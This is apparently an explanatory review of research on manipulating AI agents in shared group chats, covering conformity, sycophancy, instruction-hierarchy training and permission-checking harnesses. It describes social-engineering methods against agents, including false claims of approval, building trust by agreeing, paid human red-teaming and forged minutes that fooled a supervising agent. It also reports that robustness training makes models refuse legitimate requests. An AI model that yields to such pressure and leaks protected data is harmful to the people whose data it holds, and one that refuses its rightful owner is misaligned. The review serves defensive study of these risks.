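Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded, give some reason to expect capable models to do better. When Metales and colleagues added a note that all three copies reprinted one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the false claims, while Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 hardly changed. But Gemini seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a count of sources. It rejected true claims as well when the note was present, and without a note it had accepted 64% of the claims on the strength of one report.

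### Yielding in order to fit in

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence (treating other people's answers as evidence) from normative influence (wanting to fit in). Someone who goes along only to fit in may still privately disagree. Hu and Qu attribute most of the effect they found to informational influence.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (April 2026) that models show both. They had models vote on whether a group of twenty should display bananas or apples in a room, a decision with no right answer. Before the vote, the prompt told the model which fruit it privately preferred and that other members preferred the other one.

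To measure normative influence, the researchers changed one sentence to say either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see how each member had voted. A public vote doesn't make the other members better informed about fruit, so any extra conformity should come from the audience. To measure informational influence, they varied whether the other members had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

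Four of the six models conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 did not, but it conformed much more when the vote would count in its performance review or when it would keep working with the same people. Five models conformed more when the others had seen the room. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

These results don't contradict Hu and Qu's. The other members' statements were the same in the secret and public ballots, so any effect of the repeated text cancels out when the two are compared. A model can respond mainly to the text and still respond a little more when its vote is public.

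The claim about motive is weaker. The prompt cast the model as a member of a meeting, so the model may simply have done what such a person would do. Bajaj and Tiganj prefer to describe deference to experts as a learned heuristic, since a model in these experiments faces no social consequences for disagreeing. The public ballot results could also reflect a learned heuristic. The 120 votes per condition are also weaker evidence than that number suggests, because five of the models ran at settings that make them give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time.

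For security, the reason matters less than the fact that mentioning an audience can change a model's decision. A shared agent usually replies in public, and anyone in the channel can remind it that colleagues are watching or will judge its work. Going along with others about fruit is harmless, but nobody has tested whether such reminders can get a current agent to release something it should withhold.

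Bito and colleagues also tested whether one speaker could gain influence. They gave the models a record of earlier discussions in which other members had backed a particular speaker on unrelated matters. This made four of the six models more likely to follow that speaker about the fruit. In three models, some of this influence passed to a stranger who wore a shirt of the same colour. Lena could therefore help Tom by agreeing with him about meeting times weeks before he asks for the salary sheet.

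### What happens inside the models

Researchers can also look for the effect in a model's internal activity. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at each layer. To test whether part of the internal state helps cause an answer, they can copy that part from one run into another and check whether the answer changes.

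*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) tested models on questions that came with a user's wrong opinion. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, began to clearly favor the user's answer at about layer 19. Copying a late layer's state from a run without the opinion into a run with it made the model agree with the user less often, and copying in the other direction made it agree more often.

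In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, published in September 2026, Chen, Ying and colleagues compared runs containing a wrong opinion with runs in which they had swapped the letters of two options. The swap also makes the model choose a different letter, but without involving an opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model selected its answer from layer 17 onwards in both cases, but the opinion had begun to affect the result earlier, by about layer 12. A few *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text, carried the opinion. Switching those heads off removed most of the agreement and barely reduced accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

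Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so the heads were not just copying a letter. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that rewording the assertion hardly changed its effect. But when the user only asked whether the model was sure, six of the ten were different, and some of them seemed to suppress the correct answer. If this also happens in current models, a colleague who merely expresses doubt would influence the model through a different mechanism from one who asserts something false, and a defence against one might not work against the other.

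Chen and colleagues studied a single opinion from a single user. Repeating their analysis with a line that has no speaker and with six speakers would directly test Hu and Qu's explanation by showing whether the same attention heads are involved in both cases. Bito and colleagues compared the two kinds of influence inside Llama 3.1 70B and found that they changed its early layers in different directions. However, they used different sentences for each kind, so some internal difference was almost inevitable.

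It is also unclear whether a model that yields has lost the right answer or only stopped giving it. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, trained simple classifiers to read the correct option from a model's internal state. After a physician's wrong hint, the classifiers' accuracy on Gemma 2 9B fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers call this erasure. But a score that far below chance suggests that the classifiers were reading the hinted option instead, and knowledge of the correct one could survive elsewhere. That is consistent with one of their examples, in which the model worked through a diabetic patient's symptoms correctly, then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning.

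*Silent Dissent* (October 2026) supports the second possibility. Agents that had given in to a majority still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, even when the researchers hid that answer from them. In Llama, the researchers could barely read the fact while the earlier answer remained in view.

### Why studies disagree about expertise

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, claimed expertise made little difference to most models. Seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average when the user claimed no particular expertise. When the user claimed to be an expert instead of a beginner, the rate changed by less than 4 percentage points for six of the models and rose by about 7 for the seventh, Pythia 6.9B. Joswin and colleagues found the opposite in July 2026. On medical questions that the models had answered correctly alone, a wrong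 hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had little effect.

One difference is that Wang and colleagues' users described their own expertise ("I am… and I believe"), whereas Joswin and colleagues attributed the hint to someone else. Wang and colleagues also tried the third person. They concluded that models ignore expertise, but the figures in their appendix are less uniform than that implies. The table gives the percentage of questions on which two of the models agreed with the wrong opinion.

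| Model and wording | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first person | 48.7 | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third person | 23.9 | 37.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first person | 43.0 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, third person | 23.5 | 31.6 | 34.1 |

When opinions were stated in the third person, all four models trained to follow instructions agreed more with an advanced expert than with a beginner, by 6 to 11 points. The other three models showed little difference or agreed more with the beginner. Perhaps the four models follow the user so readily that the user's title makes little difference, but give more weight to credentials when judging a third party's opinion. Experts did increase errors in the studies by Hu and Qu and by Bajaj and Tiganj, and those experts were also third parties.

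The wording and order of the prompts may also have contributed. Joswin and colleagues used recognised stages of a medical career, while some of Wang and colleagues' titles were vague or odd, such as "a Capable in Econometrics". Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put the hint after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it increased agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. The position of the hint could explain a larger overall effect in Joswin and colleagues' study, but not why the physician had so much more influence than the student.

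If the first explanation is right, Tom would gain little by boasting about his own position and more by reporting what the finance director thinks. However, all of these models are small, and none of the studies involved a request that needed permission.

### Why counting voices is a poor defence

An owner might tell an agent to accept a claim only after several people confirm it. Metales and colleagues simulated similar rules for a system that learns from news reports. A rule requiring three reports accepted every widely copied false claim but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer reports. A rule requiring two groups of reports that were not copies of each other still accepted 57% of the copied false claims, because the software sometimes failed to recognise a copy. That rule accepted all of them when the attacker reworded the copies or when two sources agreed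 on the lie in advance.

Tom and Lena are two such sources. Chat software can use account IDs to tell one person who posts four times from four people who post once, an advantage over someone reading the news. But the IDs don't show whether Lena heard about the approval from Priya or Tom.

Removing duplicate messages is a partial remedy. When Metales and colleagues showed models only one report from each detected group of copies, the share of copied falsehoods the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. It helped least with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already accepted a single report. Hu and Qu's results suggest the same limit applies in a chat, because a single line with no named speaker changed most of the correct answers in their test of repetition.

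Software can also make a claim more persuasive by losing track of who made it. In that test, a wrong answer from one named speaker changed 51.3% of correct answers, and the same answer with no name changed 91.6%. An agent's memory also loses the source when it stores "Priya approved the request" instead of "Tom believes Priya approved the request." When the agent later looks up the request, it finds one unattributed statement, without Tom having to post anything.

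## Training models to resist manipulation

Most experiments so far tested models as their developers released them. Part of the models' vulnerability to manipulation may come from what ordinary training leaves out, and developers can change how they train models.

### One context and one score

Yang and colleagues trace the difficulty with several users to the two stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the first, instruction tuning, the model learns to give a good response *y* to a context *x* by minimising the average of

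−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

where *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the response, a word or part of one. The sum is small when the model gives every token of the good response a high probability.

The second stage is preference training. People compare two responses to the same context, and a separate reward model learns to give each response a score *r* by maximising the average of

log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

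where *y*⁺ is the response they preferred, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The assistant then learns to produce responses that score highly.

Neither formula records whose request a response served, so the scores depend on whose side the people comparing responses take. Suppose that they compare sending Tom the salary sheet with declining, and a fraction *f* of them prefer sending it. The reward model fits their choices best when

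*r*(send) − *r*(decline) = log(*f* / (1 − *f*)).

If half of them judge as Tom would and half as Priya would, *f* is one half and the two responses score equally, even though one response breaks Priya's rule. If they all judge as the person asking would, which is natural when a chat has only one user, sending the sheet scores far higher.

Training models on users' approval can make them more susceptible to manipulation. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, recounts that OpenAI found that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users had made a model more sycophantic. Only the person who received an answer rates it, even when the answer affects other people.

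The same formulas could produce a different outcome if the context included Priya's rule and the people comparing responses read it first. Few of them would then prefer a response that sends the sheet. The problem is therefore in the training data at least as much as in the objectives. Yang and colleagues did not test their explanation by training a model on conversations with several users, so it remains a plausible inference.

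### Ranking the sources of instructions

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024) that models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from a stranger. They tried to train models to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools, such as web pages.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize some instructions over others, using examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible examples, a model wrote a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different priority levels and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting examples, they trained it to answer as if it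 had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed. They also trained an attacker model to hide instructions in search results, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the hidden text were absent.

Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, improved by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often on two tests designed to resemble attacks, one of which asked innocent questions about the system message.

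Wallace and colleagues assumed that a typical product involves at most three parties: the developer, one main user and outside content. They ranked types of message rather than individual people. If Priya puts "send salary data only to Priya" in the system message, Tom's request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction and should fail. But Priya and Tom both write in the user role, so the model still has to work out from the text which messages are hers. If she states her rule only in the chat, it has the same rank as Tom's request.

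### When the conflict is between two users

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, updated OpenAI's method in March. They rank system, developer, user and tool messages in that order, and define the correct behaviour with sets. *B*₀ contains every possible response, and *Cᵢ* contains the responses that satisfy role *i*. Working down the ranking,

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if any response remains, and otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁.

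If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't satisfy both, so it should disregard the user's request.

The definition doesn't resolve conflicts between people in the same role. If Priya's message permits only declining and Tom's permits only sending the sheet, no response satisfies the user role as a whole, and the rule would discard both messages. Guo and colleagues do tell a second model, which monitors the answers, that the later of two instructions with equal authority replaces the earlier one. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but in a shared channel it would let Tom overrule Priya by posting after her.

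*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks conversation history below the user's message, which could cause a similar problem. If chat software passes earlier messages to the model as conversation history, a refusal Priya posted ten minutes ago could carry less weight than Tom's newest message.

Other researchers have added levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked instruction by a margin that grows with the distance between levels. Two colleagues on the same level are at distance zero, so the method gives the model no reason to prefer either one's instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a fixed set of role labels in training, so a company can't simply add "owner" and "colleague"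 afterwards. It defines privilege as a property of each instruction, which could put Priya above Tom within the user role if something reliable assigns the levels.

Most of these methods teach a model to resist an attack, but colleagues usually disagree about ordinary work. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers put one harmless text-processing task in the system message and a different harmless one in the user's message, and trained two models to do the first. The models then followed the instruction hierarchy better on four benchmarks with kinds of conflict not covered in training.

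### Robust without refusing everyone

Guo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that this training works against determined people. Each training task paired a simple rule, such as never using a certain word, with code that checked whether the answer followed it. An attacker model wrote a message urging the opposite, tried it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it after seeing the result. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it followed the rule. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

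The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models. Successful attackers shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of task and model. Attackers could refine their attempts as they went.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks where an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second model monitoring answers | 43 | 7.1% |

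After training, only about one attempt in 250 succeeded, but attackers who kept trying still succeeded on more than one task in nine. An attacker model trained against the finished version also improved steadily, though more slowly when a monitor checked the answers. A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone as persistent as Katherine Long, who sent more than 140 messages to the newsroom's vending machine.

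The same study shows how such training can produce a model that refuses legitimate users. Guo and colleagues had included in the training data a few harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message described as not confidential. When they left these out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these requests included, training slightly reduced quality in ordinary chat, where the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

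In these examples, changing the rule made a forbidden request harmless. In Priya's channel the rule stays the same, and the right answer depends on who is asking. The difference matters most for claims of authority. One attack the trained model resisted was a fake system message, written inside a user's message, that gave the attacker authority. Disbelieving it was always correct, because real system messages arrive in the system role. But Priya's real approval and Tom's false report of it both arrive in the user role, so a model that had learned to distrust every claim of authority in that role would refuse its owner.

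Training a model to rank instructions can also make it ignore people who are right. The employee who warned the shop agents in Anthropic's office about their illegal onion contract had no authority over the plan. A model trained to answer as though it had never seen a lower-ranked objection would lose that kind of help. Models need to separate the request in a message from the information in it, and a test that scores only whether the model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction can't measure this.

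### A quiz with misleading players

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) measures both how well models resist wrong answers and how well they learn from right ones. In its benchmark, KAIROS, a model answers a multiple-choice question alone, then answers it again as part of a quiz, where it sees the answers of three to six simulated players and a record of four earlier rounds. The questions cover reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity.

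The researchers varied how often the players had agreed with the model in earlier rounds, from never to always, and treated this as the level of trust. They also varied whether the players now supported or opposed the model's original answer, and divided opposition into easy and hard kinds.

Trust made the model follow the players more, whether or not they were right. When Qwen2.5-14B faced the easy kind of opposition, it kept 73.6% of its correct answers if the players had never agreed with it before, and 51.2% if they always had. It corrected 67.1% of its mistakes if they had never agreed with it, and 72.5% if they always had. A history of agreement therefore lowered the share of correct answers it kept by 22.4 percentage points, but raised the share of mistakes it corrected by only 5.4. Lena could gain influence by agreeing with the model, without showing that she was reliable.

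A simple formula connects these rates to accuracy. If a model is right alone with probability *p*, keeps a correct answer with probability *R* (its resistance) and corrects a wrong one with probability *U* (its utility), then

accuracy in the quiz = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*U*.

Two models can both have *R* = 85% and *U* = 20% but differ in how often they are right alone. A model that is right 50% of the time alone is right 52.5% of the time in the quiz, while one that is right 80% of the time alone falls to 72%. The second model looks more fragile because it has more correct answers to lose, but both respond to the other players in the same way.

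This may explain why the results on model size are inconsistent. The August 2025 paper concludes that larger models resist social influence better, but in its detailed figures the 3-billion-parameter models lost 6.3% of their accuracy in the quiz, while the 14-billion-parameter models lost 12.2%. The later conference version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, again finds that larger models are more resilient.

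### Prompts, examples or rewards

Song and colleagues compared several ways to improve five small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. One prompt encouraged the model to trust its own judgement, and another asked it to reconsider its answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from quiz questions paired with the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model wrote eight answers to each question and learned to favour those that scored better than the others. The table gives average accuracy.

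| Method | Alone | In the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 65.6% | 60.7% |

Encouraging prompts mainly helped models working alone. On reasoning questions, the prompt to trust its own judgement raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46% to 68% when it worked alone, but only from 46% to 48% in the quiz. Average quiz accuracy across all models was 52.4% with or without this prompt. The prompt to reconsider lowered it to 48.2%.

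Supervised fine-tuning made the models easier to sway toward both right and wrong answers. The share of correct answers they kept fell by 16 percentage points, and the share of mistakes they corrected rose by nearly 7. Under the easy kind of opposition, Llama 3.2 3B went from correcting 44.1% of its mistakes to correcting 94.5%. A model could do that by learning to copy the other players, which would also explain why it often did worse when copying didn't lead to the right answer.

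Reinforcement learning raised the models' accuracy by more than 8 points both alone and in the quiz, but the drop between the two hardly changed, from 4.7 points to 4.9. Song and colleagues describe this result as preserved robustness in one passage and as a cost to robustness in another. The averages fit the first description better, since the models were about as easy to mislead after training as before.

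Training without other players reduced robustness. On reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.2% alone and 65.9% in the quiz after reinforcement learning without them. When the training questions included other players, the same method produced scores of 73.8% alone and 72.9% in the quiz. A developer who tested the models only on their own would choose the first, which does worse with other players. Rewarding the model for debating with itself gave no advantage over a plain reward for correct answers, and training only on the questions it found difficult made it less robust.

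KAIROS shows that training a model in a group can keep it from losing accuracy in groups without teaching it to ignore everyone. But the training uses a quiz in which every question has one correct answer and no player has more rights than another. A model could do well on it and still send a salary sheet to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The quiz also doesn't test whether the model would refuse someone who is allowed, because no player makes requests.

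### Telling pressure from evidence

Work on sycophancy faces the same problem with a single user. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, note that a single reward score doesn't distinguish giving up a correct answer under pressure from ignoring relevant information in the context. They replaced it with a five-part reward that separately scores resisting pressure, using the context, staying consistent, not agreeing for its own sake, and being correct. On a separate benchmark, one type of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points, although the training had not included that form of pressure.

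Telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it more sycophantic or make it overcorrect. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), a study of questions that assume the user's view is correct, this instruction made Llama agree with users even more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus became more likely to disagree with users than they were with no instruction. By the study's own account, a model that ignored everything users wrote would also do well on its measure.

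*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests for this directly. Its benchmark presents each question under six conditions, including correct and incorrect pressure from the user, useful new information, and incorrect pressure combined with information that should change the answer. The accompanying method needs no training. The model first identifies which words are pressure and which are evidence, and software then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the evidence. Averaged over five models, the method reduced yielding to pressure by 18.8 points compared with the best alternative, and increased justified changes of answer by 5.5 points when both pressure and evidence were present.

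Pressure and evidence are harder to separate in a group chat. Tom's remark that he will be blamed is pressure, and a dated approval from Priya would be evidence. His statement that Priya approved the request is both. The agent should act on it if it is true, but if it is false, it is the main part of the deception. Attention steering can help a model use the evidence it has, but it can't establish whether that evidence is real. Katherine Long's forged board minutes, for example, looked like the kind of document that attention steering would amplify.

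He et al. trained a model against simulated fraudsters. Their training avoids part of this problem because it rewarded the model for checking claims, but it included no coworkers who might give a correct warning.

### What the companies report

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to break it, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

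Anthropic similarly reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. The company later called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection through content the agent reads. That model refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as other recent Claude models.

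TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. In a group chat, a colleague could use both routes by typing a request and then linking to a document that supports it.

These tests mostly use requests that a model should refuse from anyone, such as help with a cyberattack or fraud, so they don't measure whether the model can tell an owner from a colleague. GPT-6 Astra resisted every group in Wu and colleagues' software task but disclosed private facts in Gupta and colleagues' tests, where nobody was malicious.

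Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a statement that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

The company's written rules come closer to what an agent needs in Priya's channel. OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec, which asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask questions where appropriate. Its example of a third party misleading the assistant is a website with hidden instructions. A colleague who tells a false story is harder to classify, because the assistant may be supposed to help that colleague with other things.

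### Training examples for a group chat

None of these training methods has been tested in a live group chat. The evidence comes from prepared prompts, simulated players and people attacking a model one at a time. Ranking messages by role, rewarding each part of a response separately and steering attention might all help in group chats, but each could also fail in ways that a single-user benchmark would miss.

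The results suggest that better training data would include paired examples. Guo and colleagues reduced over-refusal by pairing forbidden requests with harmless ones that resembled them. For a shared agent, the pair would be an identically worded request sent once by Priya and once by Tom, and training would reward the model for helping one and declining the other. KAIROS suggests a second kind of pair, in which several colleagues object to the agent's plan and are right in one version and wrong in the other. A model could not pass the first pair by refusing everyone, or the second by ignoring every group.

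Simulations can supply such pairs because their designers decide in advance what Priya has approved. Real chat logs are a poorer source because they contain Tom's claim and the agent's response, but look the same whether Priya gave her approval in a corridor or never gave it. Somebody would have to ask her before the correct response could be rewarded in training.

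## Checks on identity and permission outside the model

Training can make a model harder to persuade, but a patient person may still succeed eventually. To guard against this, ordinary software can check whether each action the model proposes is allowed. The model still reads the chat and works out what people want, but it cannot override the check, and flattery or pressure from people in the chat has no effect on it. In Boots's October experiment, a check of this kind blocked every unauthorised action the agent attempted.

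OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise*, recommends controls that keep working when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. It calls instructions alone a weak defence. It also warns against relying only on advisory checks, such as a review by a second model, to prevent actions that must never happen automatically. Project Vend's supervising agent was a check of this kind, and it accepted forged board minutes.

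### One request, step by step

Suppose Priya's company has put such software around her agent. It holds a table of permissions:

| Action | Priya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a meeting room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the headcount list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Receive the salary sheet | Yes | Only if Priya approves | Only if Priya approves |
| Delete the payroll folder | After a second confirmation | No | No |

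Tom writes that Priya approved his request for the salary sheet and that the auditors are waiting. This time the model believes him.

1. Slack delivers the message with the fixed ID of Tom's account. The software looks up the ID in the staff directory and records that the request comes from Tom. It keeps this record outside the text that the model reads, so nothing Tom types can change it.
2. The model proposes an action, which is to send the salary sheet to Tom.
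3. The software finds the entry for Tom and the salary sheet. The entry requires Priya's approval, so the software holds the action.
4. The software messages Priya's own account, naming the file and the recipient. She can approve or decline with a button.
5. Priya declines, and the software cancels the action. If she had approved, the permission would have covered this file and this recipient for an hour.
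6. The software logs who asked, what the agent proposed, who decided and what happened.

The software does not check whether there is an audit. Lena's support makes no difference either, because the table has no entry for how many people agree.

Several of these details follow OpenAI's advice to show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, and to prefer temporary grants to permanent ones. Approval matters most for irreversible actions, and OpenAI points out that disclosure is often irreversible.

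Approving each file transfer is not enough, however, if the agent can disclose the same information in another way. In a group chat, it could simply paste the salaries into its reply. The software therefore has to check who can read the reply. Let *R* be the set of people in the channel, and let *Auth*(*r*, *d*) be 1 if person *r* may see the data *d* and 0 if not. The agent may post *d* only if

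∏ *Auth*(*r*, *d*) = 1, multiplied over everyone in *R*.

If Priya herself asks for the salaries in the finance channel, the product is 0 because Tom can read the answer. The agent should reply to her privately.

### What a fixed ID can and cannot establish

A person who changes their display name keeps the same account ID. An impostor on Discord copied the owner's name and passed as the owner by moving to a new channel. Software that compared account IDs on every message would have prevented this. Putting the ID into the prompt is weaker, because the model might not check it.

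A fixed ID doesn't help when somebody steals the account. Online services usually recognise a logged-in user by a token, a piece of data that stands in for the password, so anyone who copies it can act as that user. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting these tokens. If a thief has taken over Priya's Slack account, the approval request needs to go outside that account, such as to a separate device or a second administrator.

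Recovering from a theft takes more than stopping the agent. OpenAI notes that ending a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

A real colleague who lies can pass the ID check. The permission table stops Tom from getting the salary sheet by deceiving the agent, but he can still try to deceive Priya into approving the request. She can judge his story better than the agent can, because she knows whether she approved the request that morning.

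Tom can also misuse the permissions he has. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody authorised it to do. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for a new commitment. This is harder in a group chat, where the agent often learns its task from people who might be lying about it.

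### Written rules and filtered requests

Yang and colleagues tested two simpler remedies on scenarios in which users gave conflicting instructions. One, a *policy manifest*, added a registry of authenticated identities, roles and authority levels to the prompt, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. The model still received every request and had to apply the policy itself. The other, an *oracle gate*, passed the model only the requests from the users with the highest authority.

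The table shows how accurately the models carried out the instructions they should have followed, before and after each change. It doesn't measure leaks.

| Model | With the policy manifest | With the oracle gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% → 68.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% → 81.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5% → 45.5% | 49.5% → 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% → 67.5% | 60.3% → 55.2% |

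The manifest helped Qwen3-30B and harmed Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for the two GPT models could be due to chance. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent will follow a correct list of people and their ranks.

The oracle gate raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 5.2. Yang and colleagues explain that filtering makes it easier to decide whom to obey but can remove context that the model needs. For example, the agent can't follow Priya's instruction to use the dates Tom suggested if the software has deleted Tom's message.

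This is a real risk, but it may not explain the result for Qwen3-30B. In another test, the same model handled each top-ranking user alone, also without the lower-ranking requests, and its accuracy rose by 11 points. The 5.2-point drop may also be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 11.1 points to a gain of 0.7.

The gate was also only a diagnostic tool, since it knew the correct ranking in advance. For a real agent, checking proposed actions is safer than deleting messages, because the agent can still read Tom's dates, or his warning that a payment is about to go to the wrong account, without giving him control over the payroll folder.

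### Harness-MU

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its instructions, data and tools. In June, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, tested one designed for agents with several users. Its permission function, *Auth*(*u*, *m*), is 1 if the policy allows user *u* to see the protected text *m*, such as a password, and 0 otherwise. If *rₖ* is the reply to user *k*, and *leak*(*rₖ*, *m*) is 1 when that reply contains *m*, the replies must satisfy

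Σ *leak*(*rₖ*, *m*) × (1 − *Auth*(*uₖ*, *m*)) = 0,

summed over all users and all protected texts. A term equals 1 only when a reply contains something its recipient may not see, so a single leak breaks the rule. The harness has four components:

- The Gatekeeper is ordinary code that works out each user's permissions from the written policy before any model runs.
- The Mediator is a model that plans how to treat each user, for example by granting the request or by refusing and offering other help. It receives the permissions as fixed facts.
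- The Workers are separate model calls, one for each user. A Worker sees only its own user's conversation, so Tom can't insert text into the one that produces Priya's answer.
- The ComplianceChecker is ordinary code that searches every reply for protected text. If it finds any that the recipient may not see, it replaces the reply with a standard refusal.

Fan and colleagues used the access-control scenarios from Muses-Bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro played the users and adapted its approach to the agent's answers. Conversations lasted up to ten turns when DeepSeek was also the agent and up to five with the other models. As before, the privacy score measures how well the agent refused unauthorised users and the utility score how well it served authorised ones, both in per cent.

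| Model | Privacy: model alone | Privacy: harness before the final check | Privacy: full harness | Utility: model alone → full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 |

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look because the ComplianceChecker and the privacy score use the same test. Both check whether a reply contains the exact protected text, ignoring capitalization. The checker removes every reply that would count as a leak, so the score has to be 100. If an agent told Tom that Lena earns "a little under sixty thousand", the checker wouldn't block the reply and the score wouldn't count it as a leak. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks could get past this kind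 of matching.

The middle column shows that planning and separate Workers barely improved privacy on their own. The Workers leaked protected text, so they must still have had access to it. It would be safer never to give the salary sheet to the Worker that answers Tom.

Planning and separation made the agents far more useful, because a Worker told that its user has permission doesn't have to weigh that person's request against everyone else's. GPT-4.1 nano still failed to help about four in ten authorised users. The final check didn't cause those failures, since it never blocks text that the recipient is allowed to see. A harness can stop a model from disclosing something, but it can't make the model answer. For a simple request such as a file, the software could avoid this problem by sending the file directly once the permission check has passed.

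With DeepSeek, the harness used an average of 50.6 model calls per scenario instead of 6.1, and about 152,000 tokens instead of 30,000. It still finished 11% sooner because the Workers ran in parallel and each had less text to process.

The Mediator also handles conflicting instructions more flexibly than the oracle gate. If a senior user wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely" and a junior one wants three bullet points, the agent can do both. It drops the junior request only if it is incompatible with the senior one, for example if it asks for a different ending. With this method, accuracy on the top-ranking users' conflicting instructions rose from 87.0% to 97.4% for DeepSeek and from 30.9% to 78.1% for GPT-4.1 nano. The Workers could revise their answers after code listed the unmet requirements. Code can check an ending or a word limit, but it can't easily check whether a letter is tactful.

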